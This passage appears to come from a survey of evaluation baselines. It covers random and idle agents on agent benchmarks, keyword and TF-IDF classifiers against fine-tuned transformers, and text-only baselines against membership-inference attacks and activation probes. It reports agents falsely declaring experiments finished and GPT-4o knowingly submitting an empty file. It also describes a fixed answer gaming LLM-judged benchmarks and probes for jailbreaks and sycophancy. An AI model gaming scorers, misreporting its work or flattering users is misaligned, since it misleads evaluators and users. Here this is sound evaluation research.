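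Fernandez and colleagues attribute the random agent's 0.184 to tests that reach statistical significance by chance, but their own counts suggest that most of it comes from half marks. The agent's data showed a significant pattern in only 15 of 384 tests, or 4%. A non-significant pattern in the expected direction earns half a mark, and random data will often produce one.

Earlier runs of the random agent exposed scoring rules that were too easy. One rule gave credit for any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and a player who chooses at random will almost always cooperate at least once. The new rule requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated. In a game about combining elements to discover new ones, the researchers tightened two rules and dropped a third, which random play satisfied automatically. In the current version, the random agent scores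 zero on human patterns in that game, and it passes each rule in at most two of its ten sessions.

The four inexpensive models in the main comparison averaged 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4. The lowest score, from a Qwen3 model, is below the random floor, mainly because the model abandoned many experiments. It averaged 48.3 in the 41 of its 100 sessions that had enough data to test for human patterns.

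On the foraging game, all four models scored below the random agent's 32.6, even when counting only sessions with enough data. They scored low because they stayed in patches too long. A good forager leaves a patch when its yield drops below what it could get elsewhere, but the models chose to stay 96% of the time. Their choices matched the best strategy less often than random choices did. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its single session, so the game is not beyond current models.

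Whether a do-nothing agent or a random one is harder to beat depends on the benchmark. A do-nothing agent would score close to zero on CogArena because it would produce no data. On τ-bench, a random agent would probably do worse than a do-nothing one, because random changes to the database would make it fail tasks that require no changes.

### Credit for an empty or fixed answer

Some scorers reward the form of a submission even when its content is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from a simulated service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original scorer checked the format and whether the records were consistent with the agent's own report, but did not compare them with the true records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

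Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a fixed answer unrelated to the question could reach top-ranked scores on three popular benchmarks in which a language model grades free text. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%.

### If no real agent idles

An idle agent's score is relevant to real agents because they sometimes stop too soon. Of the 400 CogArena sessions with the four models, 191 ended because the agent declared the experiment finished when it was not. After *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web agent on short exercises, the median length of its runs on a version of WebArena fell from 40 steps to 8. On one ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o failed to fetch the data in 16 of 30 runs and knowingly submitted a file with no records. A fault at the model provider can also produce an empty run, so *Learning by Doing* (2026), which tests agents on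 τ³-bench, counts an empty response from the provider as a failure.

The floor also matters for agents that never stop early. Suppose that a share $f$ of the tasks need no change, and that an agent passes a share $r$ of those and a share $a$ of the rest. Its score is

$$f r + (1-f)\,a.$$

On τ-bench's airline tasks $f$ is 0.38, so more than a third of the score depends on whether the agent leaves things alone. Consider two invented agents, one quick to act and one cautious:

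| Agent | Passed, of 31 tasks that need a change | Passed, of 19 that need none | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 15 | 6 | 42% |
| Cautious | 8 | 16 | 48% |
| Do-nothing | 0 | 19 | 38% |

The cautious agent ranks first although it completes about half as many of the tasks that require action. If each agent kept its pass rates on the retail tasks, where only about 6% need no change, the eager agent would lead by 47% to 29%. Rescaling the scores by the floor would not change either ranking, because it applies the same linear adjustment to both agents. Reporting results separately for tasks that require action and tasks that need no change would show the difference, and a company could then decide whether wrongly granting a refund does it more harm than leaving a customer without help.

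In ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues had models do all the deduplication themselves, and neither Llama 3.3 70B nor GPT-4o mini delivered any correct records. The original scorer still gave Llama 0.523 and GPT-4o mini 0, because only Llama submitted anything. GPT-4o got 0.614 from the same scorer, only 0.09 more than Llama, but averaged 0.400 when they compared its records with the true ones.

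## Keyword rules and word counts against fine-tuned transformers

Text-classification baselines that use the words of a text but ignore how they fit together are stronger than constant predictors. On several tasks, such baselines have scored within five points of fine-tuned transformers, and on a few they have scored higher.

### One word, a list, one rule

A hand-made list of keywords catches more spam than a single word does, but each new word brings false alarms of its own.

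Keyword lists can compete with language models on narrow topics. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes dictionaries that tag paragraphs about wages or labour in summaries of a central bank's talks with firms. Against labels that people agreed on, the dictionaries had a higher F1 but lower precision than a language-model classifier, so their recall must have been higher. This is despite the weaknesses listed in the paper, which include missing words and the risk that a dictionary can go out of date when editors or drafting habits change.

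A program can also choose the keyword. In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) tested 1R, a learner that classifies examples by a single attribute. For each value of an attribute, 1R predicts the most common label among training examples with that value. It then keeps the attribute that gives the fewest training errors. If each attribute is the presence or absence of a word, 1R selects the keyword with the fewest training errors.

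Holte compared 1R with C4, which builds decision trees from many attributes, on 16 datasets, none of them text. 1R's accuracy was 5.7 points lower on average, but only 3.1 points lower when two of the datasets are left out. In predicting the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 16 votes, 1R scored 95.2% and C4 95.6%. When Holte removed the most informative vote, 1R fell to 86.8% and C4 to 89.4%. But a small difference doesn't always mean that one attribute is enough. On two datasets, 1R did worse than the majority baseline, and C4 beat that baseline by less than two points.

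A one-word rule splits texts into two groups, so it can use at most two labels and is unsuitable for sorting news into 20 topics. It can also fit a coincidence in the training data. Holte deleted attributes that identified individual examples, as a patient's name would, because a rule built on one fits the training data perfectly but is useless on new data. Rare words can cause the same problem, so text classifiers often ignore words that occur in only a few training texts.

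### What word counts keep and lose

A bag-of-words classifier turns each text into a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and uses all of them to classify the text. For example, five short reviews, labelled by whether the writer liked the food, might have a vocabulary of six words. If "the", "food" and "was" occur once in each review, only the counts for the other three words differ.

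| Review | good | bad | not | Liked the food? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The food was good | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2. The food was not good | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3. The food was bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 4. The food was not bad | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5. The food was good, not bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

A linear classifier gives each word a weight $w$, multiplies it by the word's count $x$ and adds up the results:

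$$s = b + w_{\text{good}}x_{\text{good}} + w_{\text{bad}}x_{\text{bad}} + w_{\text{not}}x_{\text{not}}.$$

The model outputs "yes" if $s$ is positive. No choice of weights classifies the first four reviews correctly. Reviews 1 and 4 need positive scores, which add up to $2b + w_{\text{good}} + w_{\text{bad}} + w_{\text{not}}$. Reviews 2 and 3 need negative scores, but their scores add up to the same expression, which can't be both positive and negative. The model fails because "not" has a single weight, while its effect depends on the word that follows.

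A random forest can learn that "good" means something different when "not" is also present. But it can't distinguish review 5 from "The food was bad, not good", which has the same word counts and the opposite meaning.

Counting pairs of neighbouring words, or bigrams, solves both problems here. With weights of 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", −2 for "not good" and 2 for "not bad", a linear classifier correctly classifies all five reviews and the reversed one. It still gets "The food was not very good" wrong, because "very" separates "not" from "good".

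Before counting words, researchers often also delete stop words, very common words such as "the", and many standard lists include "not". With such a list, Reviews 1 and 2 become identical. The word-count baseline in *Evaluating Modeling Approaches for Experience-Level Classification in Job Description* (2026) drops stop words, which probably does little harm in job advertisements. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) keeps them because "not" and "without" can change the meaning of a software vulnerability description.

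Most recent baselines replace raw counts with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. In its basic form, the weight of word $t$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)},$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the word's count in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, a word found in half of them has its count multiplied by 0.69, and a word found in only ten has its count multiplied by 6.9. "The", "food" and "was" occur in all five reviews above, so their weight there is zero.

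A linear model then learns one weight per word or bigram. Logistic regression converts the sum $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and fits weights that make the training labels probable without growing too large. A linear support vector machine (SVM) fits weights that leave the widest margin between the classes. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in each class and adds up the logarithms of those frequencies, without optimizing the weights. *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, a survey from 2001, ranked SVMs among the best text classifiers of the time and naive Bayes near the bottom.

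### Five tasks, two kinds of model

In five papers from 2026, researchers trained both kinds of model on the same task. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) flagged five kinds of harmful Polish text, such as hate and crime. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) classified 16,000 US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published as sensitive or non-sensitive. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) predicted which articles belonged in medical reviews of 15 classes of drugs.

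The other two tasks depend more on what a writer implies. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) is about detecting tweets that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. *MISO-BR* (Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti, 2026) is about detecting misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese posts.

| Task | Metric | Best word-count model | Fine-tuned transformer | Transformer's lead |
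|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Polish text, validation data | macro-F1 | 0.868 | HerBERT 0.911 | 0.043 |
| Harmful Polish text, another kind of text | macro-F1 | 0.462 | HerBERT 0.496 | 0.034 |
| Sensitive cables | weighted F1 | 0.870 | BERT 0.893 | 0.024 |
| | | | RoBERTa 0.865 | −0.004 |
| Articles for drug reviews | area under precision-recall curve | 0.556 | SciDeBERTa 0.531 | −0.025 |
| | | | DeBERTa 0.474 | −0.082 |
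| Unstated premises or conclusions | macro-F1 | 0.554 | DeBERTa 0.671 | 0.117 |
| Misogyny | macro-F1 | 0.676 | BERTimbau 0.833 | 0.157 |

The word-count win on drug reviews depended partly on uneven tuning. Proboszcz and Cichosz tuned the random forest separately for each dataset but fine-tuned the transformers with one fixed set of training settings. With default settings, the forest scored 0.513, below SciDeBERTa, a transformer pretrained on scientific text. Even the tuned forest won on only eight of the 15 drug classes, and more than half of its average lead came from one of them, antihistamines, where it scored 0.640 to SciDeBERTa's 0.408.

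Tuning may also explain RoBERTa's narrow loss on the cables. Zainab and colleagues tried 25 settings for the word-count models, and say RoBERTa needs its own search for better settings. *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recommends linear models on word counts as a check for this problem, because they take little compute and can reveal a badly fine-tuned transformer. BERT's lead on the cables is uncertain. The published scores put it 2.4 points ahead of the SVM, but the paper's significance test gives an interval of 3.6 to 5.1 points, which doesn't contain that difference.

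On unstated premises, the word-count model scored 0.554 on macro-F1, little better than the score of about 0.5 expected from labels drawn at random in the right proportions. Its accuracy was 58.8%, lower than the 65.5% (97 of 148 test tweets) from always answering "nothing missing". DeBERTa reached 68.5%, clearly ahead of word counts but only three points above the majority baseline. The accuracy comparison is a little harsh, because neither model was optimised for accuracy.

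*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a larger win for word counts, which scored 89.9% over six tasks against 84.2% for the fine-tuned model Laya. The comparison was uneven because each task had its own TF-IDF classifier, trained on that task's examples, while one Laya model handled all six by reading the question and the possible answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* cautions that the result is little guide to how Laya would do if fine-tuned on the tasks where it trails most. The comparison is still relevant to a company with a single fixed question and plenty of labels, but a company whose questions keep changing would have to label new data and train another word-count model each time.

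### The compression program that seemed to beat BERT

In July 2023 a method with no trained weights appeared to outperform BERT. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, built a classifier from gzip, a common program for compressing files. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so two texts with strings in common compress better together than apart. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$ and $xy$ is the two texts joined, their distance is

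$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}.$$

The classifier labels a new text by finding the two nearest training texts and taking the label they share. Jiang and colleagues reported that it was more accurate than BERT on all five datasets chosen to be unlike BERT's pretraining data: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Swahili and romanised Chinese, and Filipino texts about dengue.

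The gzip paper also tested TF-IDF with logistic regression, but only on seven datasets outside the comparison behind the claim about BERT. This baseline beat gzip on four of them.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, filled that gap and corrected a scoring error that Sinai (2023) credits Ken Schutte with raising. When the two nearest texts had different labels, the original code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. The published accuracy was therefore how often at least one of the two texts had the right label. A user who doesn't know the right label would have to choose between the two, and a random choice would pick the right one half the time. The expected accuracy is then $(O+P)/2$, where $O$ is the accuracy when every tie that includes the right label counts as correct and $P$ is the accuracy when every such tie counts as wrong.

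The table gives accuracies on Opitz's seven datasets. Opitz set aside the Filipino dataset because its training and test data appeared to be identical, and did not rerun the romanised Chinese one.

| Dataset | Gzip, original scoring | Gzip, ties broken at random | TF-IDF and linear SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 88.9% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
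| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 68.5% | 56.3% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Ohsumed | 48.4% | 33.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| Reuters, 8 topics | 95.4% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Reuters, 52 topics | 89.2% | 83.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Average | 82.0% | 73.0% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

With fair scoring, gzip scores lower than BERT on all seven datasets, while a TF-IDF classifier nearly matches BERT's average. TF-IDF weighting contributed to that result, since the same classifier scored only 78.6% on 20 Newsgroups with raw counts.

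Opitz also kept the nearest-neighbour method and replaced only the distance. The new one compares the sets of words longer than three letters in two texts, $A$ and $B$:

$$d = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Opitz cites Gilbert's 1884 note on Finley's tornado forecasts for this overlap measure. Jiang and colleagues had illustrated their idea with two news sentences about flying robots from Japan. The sentences share one word out of 14, "flying", so their distance by Opitz's measure is 0.93. Word overlap averaged 74.4% and gzip 73.0%, even though gzip can also match parts of words, such as "robot" inside "microrobot" and "Japan" inside "Japan's". With 100 training examples per class on a large dataset drawn from Wikipedia, word overlap took about five minutes to label the test set, while gzip took almost 16 hours.

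In 2002, *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping* had already reported a similar result in response to an earlier proposal to classify texts by compression. On 20 Newsgroups, it found that naive Bayes on word counts was over three times more accurate than zipping and 17 times faster.

### What decides the gap

Word counts do best when a few words reveal the label. The diplomatic cables were an extreme case, because many had a mark such as "(C)" for "confidential" at the start of a paragraph, or a sentence stating how secret they were. On the raw cables, TF-IDF with logistic regression reached an F1 of 99.0%. After Zainab and colleagues removed the marks, it fell to 86.8%. In a comparison on the raw cables, a transformer could have led by at most one point, and the task would have been little more than a keyword search.

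Some words signal misogyny too, but many misogynistic posts contain none of them. The best word-count model found 60% of the misogynistic posts, while BERTimbau found 82% with higher precision. Passos and colleagues think word-count models detect open insults but miss irony and stereotypes. The scores are consistent with that explanation, though no one has yet checked it post by post.

A word-count model has even fewer clues when a premise is unstated. In one of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have children one day. The missing premise is that the vaccine causes infertility, which no word in the tweet expresses. Pastor and Oostdijk gave the word-count model two kinds of extra information: a parser's predictions of how the clauses were related, and the stock themes people had found in the tweet. The model's macro-F1 rose from 0.554 to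 0.624, closing more than half of the gap to DeBERTa. Neither kind of information helped DeBERTa, perhaps because it had already learned the useful part from the text.

Fine-tuned transformers can also depend on keywords. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested one that sorts texts into seven emotional classes. The model named the right emotion for 82.5% of texts with emotional keywords but only 5.2% of texts that described an emotional situation without them, where chance is 14.3%. It gave these emotional texts without keywords an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, so it probably classified many of them as neutral. That average was still well above the 0.24 for matched neutral texts, so the model had picked up something besides keywords.

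A small training set alone is a poor reason to expect word counts to beat a transformer, because the result also depends on what the transformer learned before fine-tuning. In Opitz's table, BERT beats the TF-IDF classifier on all four English datasets and loses on all three African-language ones. BERT was pretrained on English text, so in Kirundi it has to learn almost everything from a few thousand labelled articles, as a word-count model does. With only five examples per class in Kirundi, the TF-IDF classifier scored 59.6% and BERT 38.6%. By contrast, BERTimbau, which was pretrained on Portuguese text, won by a wide margin with only 716 labelled posts.

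More labels help in some cases but make little difference in others. On short tweets labelled as positive or negative, Opitz's TF-IDF classifier rose from 54.2% with five examples per class to 69.2% with 1,000. On unstated premises, DeBERTa's score changed by less than two points between 300 and 1,334 training tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk suspect that the difficulty of the task limits the score, since their five annotators disagreed on 37% of the tweets.

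Long texts favour word counts because they offer more chances for a telling word to appear and because many transformers process only the beginning. Zainab and colleagues cut the input to their transformers at 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The median sensitive cable had 276 words, so the transformers did not receive the end of more than half of them, while the word-count models could use the whole text. Running the SVM on the same shortened cables would show how much this mattered. Word counts can also do well on short texts when the task is to identify topics, which have distinctive words even in a short text. On the Wikipedia dataset, whose texts average 54 words, Jiang and colleagues' own TF-IDF baseline scored 98.2% to BERT's 99.2%.

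Górski and colleagues tested the word-count model and HerBERT on texts from a new source. These were 520 Polish prompts, mostly instructions to write something harmful, whereas most of the training texts were statements. The word-count model lost 40.6 points of macro-F1 and HerBERT lost 41.5, so HerBERT's lead shrank slightly. One might have expected the lead to grow, because transformers such as HerBERT can recognise a familiar meaning in unfamiliar words.

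HerBERT's lead instead grew, from 7.6 to 13.6 points, when measured by micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories before calculating F1. On the new prompts, HerBERT scored 0.778 and the word-count model 0.642. But 97% of those prompts belong in the "crime" category, and a classifier that flags every prompt as crime and nothing else scores 0.910, so neither model's micro-F1 is worth much here. The macro-F1 comparison also has a weakness, because it depends on the cut-offs that turn probabilities into labels. After Górski and colleagues readjusted HerBERT's cut-offs on a third of the new prompts, it scored 0.699 on the rest but flagged every safe text as crime. They report no such readjustment for the word-count model.

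When the training and test data come from the same corpus, a model can also gain points by recognising where a post came from. About 60% of the misogyny corpus came from an existing dataset, which supplied many of the harmless posts. The rest came from searches for misogynistic terms, so it contains a larger share of misogynistic posts. A transformer may be better than a word-count model at recognising the source, but Passos and colleagues don't know how much of the 0.833 this explains. They published the source of every post so that others can train a classifier to predict the source from the text and measure how much better than chance the classifier does.

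## Text-only rivals to privacy tests, activation probes and hallucination detectors

A classifier that recognises where a post came from may still usefully filter posts from the same sources. The problem is more serious when researchers use a score to support a claim about a language model. They use privacy tests to identify the texts a model learned from, activation probes to determine what it represents internally, and hallucination detectors to flag unreliable answers. These methods examine the model while it processes a text, so some or all of the score may come from the text rather than the model.

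A text-only baseline measures how well the labels can be predicted from the text alone. It uses the same texts and labels as the method under test but has no access to the language model. If it scores as high as the method, the method's score is not evidence that the method extracted any information from the model. The method may still be a good detector, but the claim about the model needs other evidence.

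### Was this text in the training data?

Copyright holders want to know whether a company trained a model on their books, and researchers want to know whether a model has already seen the questions in a benchmark. A membership inference attack tries to answer such questions from the way the model responds to a text. The simplest attack uses the model's average loss on the text's tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$:

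$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attack predicts "member" when $L$ is low. A more elaborate attack, Min-K%, looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely.

To test an attack, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). AI companies often keep their training data secret, so researchers have to guess. The benchmark WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. It is meant for models trained between those dates.

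Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested two baselines on WikiMIA that don't use a language model. A date rule predicts "member" if the latest date mentioned in a text is before 2023, because few texts mention future dates. A bag-of-words classifier was trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest. When 5% of non-members were wrongly flagged, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members, the date rule 52.3% and the bag-of-words classifier 94.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

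The baselines do well because the members and non-members come from different periods, and an attack can benefit from this too. A model trained in 2022 has a high loss on a page about a 2023 election because the names and events are new to it. It has a lower loss on a page about a 2014 election, even if that page was not in its training data, because many other pages describe the same election.

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on a particular book from 2015. The date rule would label every book from that year as training data, so it couldn't answer the question. Neither could an attack that only separates old texts from new ones, even if it scored well on WikiMIA.

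Das and colleagues found the same weakness in seven other datasets. They report AUROC for some and the share of members found at a fixed false positive rate for others.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
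| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against one month | members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

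On three datasets the baseline leads by less than one point. A near-tie is enough for the argument, which is only that a predictor could reach the score from the text alone.

In some datasets, clues other than publication date distinguished members from non-members. LAION-MI's creators had machine-translated the non-members' captions into English. The translation program never produces certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so a caption that contains one is almost certainly a member. In the Gutenberg data, both groups of books were first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collection dates. Links ended in ".htm" in older entries and ".html" in newer ones.

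For two datasets, stricter versions of the baseline scored below the attack. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA so that no author appeared in both the training and test parts, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803. When they ignored the formatting of the Gutenberg books, the baseline found 16.6% of the members. They also had to rebuild the Gutenberg dataset, which was not public, so the attack and the baseline ran on slightly different books. In both cases, the text alone still helps a lot in identifying members, but these baselines do not account for the attack's entire score.

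Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, did a similar check on six datasets, some from Meeus's earlier work, that more than ten papers had used. Their bag-of-words classifier often had a higher AUROC than the published attacks.

Das and colleagues describe the attacks as performing "worse than chance", meaning worse than a baseline with no access to the model. This is a little harsh, because the bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled members and non-members, while Min-K% needs no such training. An attack that loses to the classifier may still have extracted information from the model. The date rule is a fairer baseline because it needs no labelled examples either. But even losing to the date rule shows only that the benchmark cannot support the claim that an attack detects membership.

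### What remains on randomly split data

A better test is to draw members and non-members at random from the same collection. The Pile, a public set of training texts, has an official test set that allows this. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) cites earlier work in which Min-K% had an AUROC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA but only about 0.5 on Wikipedia pages from random splits of the Pile. This result near chance is much stronger evidence against the attack than the fact that word counts beat it.

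Maricato also repeated the text-only baselines. On 332 WikiMIA texts, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.970 and found 90% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, close to the original result. On MIMIR, a benchmark made from the Pile's random split, the same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.646 and it found 19% of the members. The date rule's AUROC fell to 0.556, which Maricato treats as chance.

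A text-only classifier should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on a truly random split, so 0.646 needs an explanation. If half of the benchmark's 1,000 documents are members, chance would typically shift the score by only about 0.02. One possible cause is that MIMIR's creators later removed some non-members to limit overlap with the training texts. Meeus and colleagues warn that this could have made members and non-members different again. For example, the remaining non-members may contain less boilerplate.

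Maricato then tested attacks that need only the model's output. These attacks prompt the model with the start of a document, sample many continuations and measure how much of the real continuation appears in them. Adding the strongest of these signals to the bag-of-words classifier raised its AUROC by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.024, so on average the samples added no measurable information about membership beyond what was in the text.

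An average can hide a few documents that the model has memorised. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile that contained an email address or telephone number and gave the model Pythia-6.9B the text just before it. In 32 tries per document, the model reproduced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%) without producing it after an unrelated text. A text-only classifier that labels documents as members or non-members cannot reproduce the address or number.

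The control with unrelated text rules out addresses that the model produces everywhere, but not those it could infer from the context, such as a work address from a person's name and employer. Maricato argues that a model could not reproduce a non-member's identifier by chance, but running the same test on non-members would check this. In a related experiment with a smaller model, at least half of the real continuation appeared in a sample for 18% of members and 4% of non-members, so some unseen text is predictable. Telephone numbers are harder to infer than email addresses, and the larger model still reproduced 9.5% of them, so some of the 83 cases are very likely memorised.

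### Word counts against activation probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict a label, such as whether the text is toxic. Most probes are linear, so they work like a linear word-count classifier, but with activations as input instead of word counts. Researchers often take a high probe score as evidence that the model represents the property being predicted.

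Whatever the probe finds in the internal states $h$, the model computed it from the text. With fixed weights, two identical texts produce identical states, so for any label $Y$ and text $x$, the mutual information $I$ satisfies

$$I(h;Y) \le I(x;Y).$$

A model's activations can make information about the label easier to use, but they cannot contain more of it than the text does. A linear probe may detect features that depend on word order or background knowledge, which a word-count classifier lacks. The useful comparison is therefore between the probe and a simple text-only classifier, such as logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which weight words by how distinctive they are. If the two perform equally well, the probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

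Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, made this comparison for four concepts. They trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and transferred them to other models by aligning the relevant parts of the internal states, without using labels from those models. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The numbers are AUROC.

| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe on Qwen | Probe carried over to Mistral |
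|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.669 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.820 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.972 |

On jailbreaks, word counts did slightly better than the probe on Qwen and far better than the one on Mistral. The probes' largest lead was on sentiment, where words such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A probe with an AUROC of 0.974 is a good jailbreak detector, but on this dataset the score doesn't show that the model has a concept of a jailbreak.

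Lee and Kondor argue that TF-IDF is fragile because its AUROC on toxicity fell to 0.668 with only 25 labelled examples, while the transferred probe needs no labels from the new model. That comparison favours the probe too much, because training the original probe also required labelled texts. The same labels could train a TF-IDF classifier, which works unchanged with any language model because it uses only the text.

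Their tests on altered data are more informative. On texts chosen so that toxic and harmless examples had similar vocabulary, TF-IDF fell from 0.904 to 0.706, while a probe carried over to a smaller Qwen model fell from 0.951 to 0.852. On jailbreaks with matched vocabulary, both fell by about 0.15 and TF-IDF stayed ahead, 0.828 to 0.778. They also tried removing every test text that contained one of the 50 most predictive words, but for jailbreaks this removed all the positive examples, so they could not compute a score. These tests deliberately take away the words TF-IDF relies on, so they show how much it depends on them but don't predict how it would do on future prompts.

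Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied it in conversations where a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back. GPT-5 then judged whether the model under study gave in. Probes read the model's internal state at the end of its reply, and a TF-IDF classifier read the words of the reply.

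| Model | Subject | TF-IDF, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 in Gemma could easily be luck, because each test set had only about 100 conversations, although the scores are averages over five splits. One of Gemma's sycophantic replies begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", which is recognizable as sycophancy from the text alone. The gap of 0.08 for opinions in Llama is harder to attribute to luck, and Baez and colleagues conclude that the activations there contain at least a little information that word counts miss.

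Their main claim is that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. A probe trained on facts scored only 0.61 on opinions, and one trained on opinions scored 0.70 on facts. The TF-IDF control was trained and tested only on the same kind, so it doesn't test this claim. If Llama uses different phrases in sycophantic answers about facts and about opinions, a text-only classifier trained on one kind would also do badly on the other.

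Baez and colleagues have other evidence that a text-only classifier could not provide. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, then added or subtracted this direction as the model wrote. In Llama, a direction derived from opinions changed the rate of sycophancy on opinions by 59 percentage points, but on facts by only 11. Intervening tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which a probe score alone cannot show.

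Another control probes the model's initial token representations, before any layer has processed the text. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) sorted texts into ten emotions, so chance is 10%. TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, scored 54.6%, and the probe on the initial representations scored 54.5%. The best probe on a later layer scored 63.6%. Word counts therefore account for 83% of that probe's lead over chance, and the remaining nine points could reflect the model's processing.

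### When an average tie hides large differences

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect violations of written rules, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They used eleven compliance and safety datasets, testing on each one after leaving it out of the training data. The probe and TF-IDF both had an average AUROC of 0.728.

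The two methods' scores were far apart on individual datasets. On a compliance dataset from which Sadhu and colleagues had removed the sentences stating each case's outcome, the probe scored 0.783 and TF-IDF 0.523. On a set of legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and TF-IDF 0.865. The probe led on five datasets and TF-IDF on six, so a study of only one or two of them could have found a clear win for either method.

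Sadhu and colleagues also replaced or deleted the rule that a case was supposed to break, and the accuracy of their probe and of the safety classifiers they tested did not change. This refutes the claim that these detectors compare a case with the rule. They may still pick up general signs of wrongdoing, which would help decide which cases a person should read first.

Researchers often use closely matched pairs of texts to remove surface cues, but the cues can survive. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers trained on broad data scored 0.976 to 0.987 on similar data but only 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of matched pairs. Matched pairs still contained useful surface cues, since text-only classifiers trained on them reached 0.865 to 0.955 on held-out pairs. Activations from three models then added nothing measurable on the set where the original classifiers had failed. A text-only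 baseline needs the same training data as the probe, because otherwise its failure may only mean that it learned the wrong words.

### Probes under harder tests

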